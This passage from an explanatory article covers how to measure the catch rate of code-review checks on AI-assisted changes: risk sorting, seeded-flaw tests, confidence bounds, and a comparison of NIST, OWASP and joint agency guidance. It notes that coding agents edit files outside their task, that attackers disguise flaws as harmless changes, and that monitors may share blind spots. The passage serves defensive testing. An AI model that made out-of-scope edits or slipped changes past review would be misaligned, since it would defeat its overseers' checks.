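At ten minutes each, the alerts would take about 85 hours to review. The reviewer would see roughly 55 false alarms for every real alert, and could be right 98% of the time by dismissing every alert. Repeated approval prompts seem to wear people down in the same way. If the shop's reviewer dismissed half of the real alerts, the check's effective catch rate would fall from 90% to 45%. *The Illusion of Safety* similarly cautions that having to sort large numbers of static-analysis warnings lets defects survive.

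Sorting changes by risk directs more of this attention to the riskiest ones. Suppose 1,000 of the changes affect logins, payments, database queries or build scripts, and these contain 8 of the 10 planted flaws. The shop runs the full check only on those 1,000. For the other 9,000, it uses a few precise rules that catch half of planted flaws and wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless changes. The table compares this design with two others, again using invented rates.

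| Design | Planted flaws caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check on every change | 9 | About 500 | 1.8% |
| Three such checks, independent, any of which can raise an alert | Almost 10 | About 1,425 | 0.7% |
| One check, then a second that confirms 90% of real alerts and 10% of false ones | About 8 | About 50 | 14% |
| Full check on risky changes, precise rules on the rest | About 8 | About 95 | 8% |

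The last two designs each make about one fewer catch but raise far fewer false alarms. That may be worthwhile if reviewers then read the remaining alerts properly.

An attacker who knows about the sorting will try to put a flaw in a change that looks harmless. Software should therefore sort changes by the files and permissions they affect, not by their titles. OWASP recommends extra scrutiny for build scripts, deployment settings and the rules files that steer coding assistants. It also warns that agents often edit files outside their task and that reviewers who focus on the requested change miss these edits. OWASP calls this the most common review failure in agentic coding but gives no figures. Reading a random sample of changes labelled low-risk in full would help a team notice sorting errors.

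### Planting known flaws

A team can't calculate its miss rate from ordinary records, because they contain only the flaws that somebody found. It can estimate the number of missed flaws from the overlap between two reviewers' findings, using a standard formula that assumes the reviewers miss flaws independently. If each finds 30 flaws and 20 of these are the same, the formula estimates 30 × 30 ÷ 20 = 45 flaws in total. The reviewers found 40 different flaws, so they would have missed about five. But if neither reviewer ever notices missing permission checks, the code could contain any number of them without changing the estimate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives a similar warning about estimators that assume models make independent errors.

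A seeded test avoids this problem because the testers know where the flaws are. Before it begins, the codebase's owner and the reviewers' manager should approve in writing what the testers may plant, how they will remove it and who can stop the test. Reviewers should know that such tests happen but not when. The team needs permission from a project's maintainers to test another organisation's project, including an open-source one.

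One or two people who don't take part in the reviews prepare the test changes and keep a private list of them. The shop's testers might include an unsafe database query, a missing check on who owns an order and a timing leak in the login page. For each flawed change, they prepare a harmless one of similar size and subject. They can also randomly give some changes a neutral description and others a falsely reassuring one, to measure how much the description affects each check.

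False policy claims need a slightly different test. A test copy of the company's assistant could tell an employee that a clause waives the second signature on a made-up invoice. The testers record whether the employee checks the official policy for the exception before approving payment. No real money should be at stake, and the testers should correct the claim as soon as the employee decides, so that it doesn't spread to colleagues.

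Seeded changes should come from the usual accounts, in the usual format and at ordinary times, so that reviewers can't tell them from real ones. They should also be rare, because reviewers would probably catch a larger share of flaws when flaws are common, which may have inflated the catch rates in some of the approval experiments. At one seeded flaw per 100 changes, a test with 30 flaws would need 3,000 changes, which would take a small team that merges 60 a week almost a year. Such a team might reasonably seed a larger share of its changes and treat the resulting catch rate as optimistic.

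The test is safest in a copy of the project that can't reach customers. If the testers have to use the live review system, a separate automatic block should stop every seeded change from merging, even after approval. When a review ends, the testers close the change and check the main codebase against their list of seeded changes. They also need to clear any copies from search indexes and assistants' memories, where an assistant could still find them.

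For every change, the testers should record each check's verdict, how long the check took and the reason for any objection. If a reviewer rejects a flawed change over a variable name and never mentions the flaw, that counts as a miss. Every check should run even when an earlier one has caught the flaw, because the team needs the full results to find shared misses. If three checks each miss 18 of 54 planted flaws and their misses are independent, about two flaws should get past all three. If ten do, the checks have a shared weakness, which the team can look for by examining those ten flaws.

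The team measures the false alarm rate on the harmless changes. Managers should not use the scores to rank reviewers, because they might then protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful.

### How much a small test can show

If the true miss rate is *m*, the probability of no misses in 30 independent trials is (1 − *m*)³⁰. At a miss rate of 9.5%, this is

0.905³⁰ ≈ 5%.

A team that catches all 30 flaws can therefore rule out miss rates above about 10% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this limit. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, a team would need about 300 catches without a miss. If a team misses three of 30 flaws, the observed miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

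These calculations require independent trials. Thirty versions of one unsafe query mostly test whether reviewers recognise that query. Even a varied set measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of flaw it contains, and an attacker can choose another kind.

Repeating a test can also change its conclusion. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* compared two ways of conducting an AI review and found a difference in a single session, but no clear difference when it repeated the comparison in independent sessions. A team should repeat any test that gives a promising result before changing its process, and run the test again whenever it switches models.

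### What official guidance expects of reviewers

The main guidance describes who should review and when, but not how well they should do it. NIST, the US standards agency, covers review in its Secure Software Development Framework. It published a draft of the new version, *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), in December 2025 and planned to finish it by 31 March 2026, though its project page lists version 1.1 as the final one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint advice on AI agents, issued in May 2026 with the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the UK and two US agencies.

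| Guidance | What it expects of review | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NIST draft | Check code against the organisation's own secure coding standards, then record and sort the issues | Whether people, tools or both do the checking, and who counts as a "qualified person" |
| OWASP cheat sheet | Read every changed file, don't approve from the description alone, and name a human owner for each change | How to tell whether the reviewer understood the change |
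| Joint advice from six agencies | Get human approval before high-impact actions, and use several independent monitors | How often the approver must be right, and how to show that monitors are independent |

The three differ on whether automatic review is enough. NIST lets each organisation choose human code review, automatic analysis or both. It says developers' review of their own code should complement other review, not replace it, and suggests using experts to look for backdoors. OWASP is stricter and rejects AI approval as a substitute for human review. The six agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. They want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when a person must approve.

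The biggest gap in the joint advice concerns the independence of monitors. Under that advice, two copies of one model reading the same planted text might count as two monitors, even though the second would add very little. The agencies' closest recommendation to seeded testing is to regularly assess whether an agent can get past safeguards, including human approval, but they don't specify a number of trials or an acceptable failure rate.

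Other agencies are concerned with the amount of code. *AI Coding Assistants* (2024), by the French and German cyber agencies ANSSI and BSI, recommends that developers generally check and reproduce generated code, and that companies expand quality assurance as developers become more productive. In March 2026, according to The Record, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to make more use of automated code review and testing.

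A team that wants a measurable standard therefore has to write its own. The shop might require its combined checks to catch at least 90% of seeded flaws in login and payment code and flag no more than 5% of harmless changes. It should set the number of trials in advance and report the range of plausible miss rates with the score. Even a perfect score on 30 flaws would barely support the 90% target.
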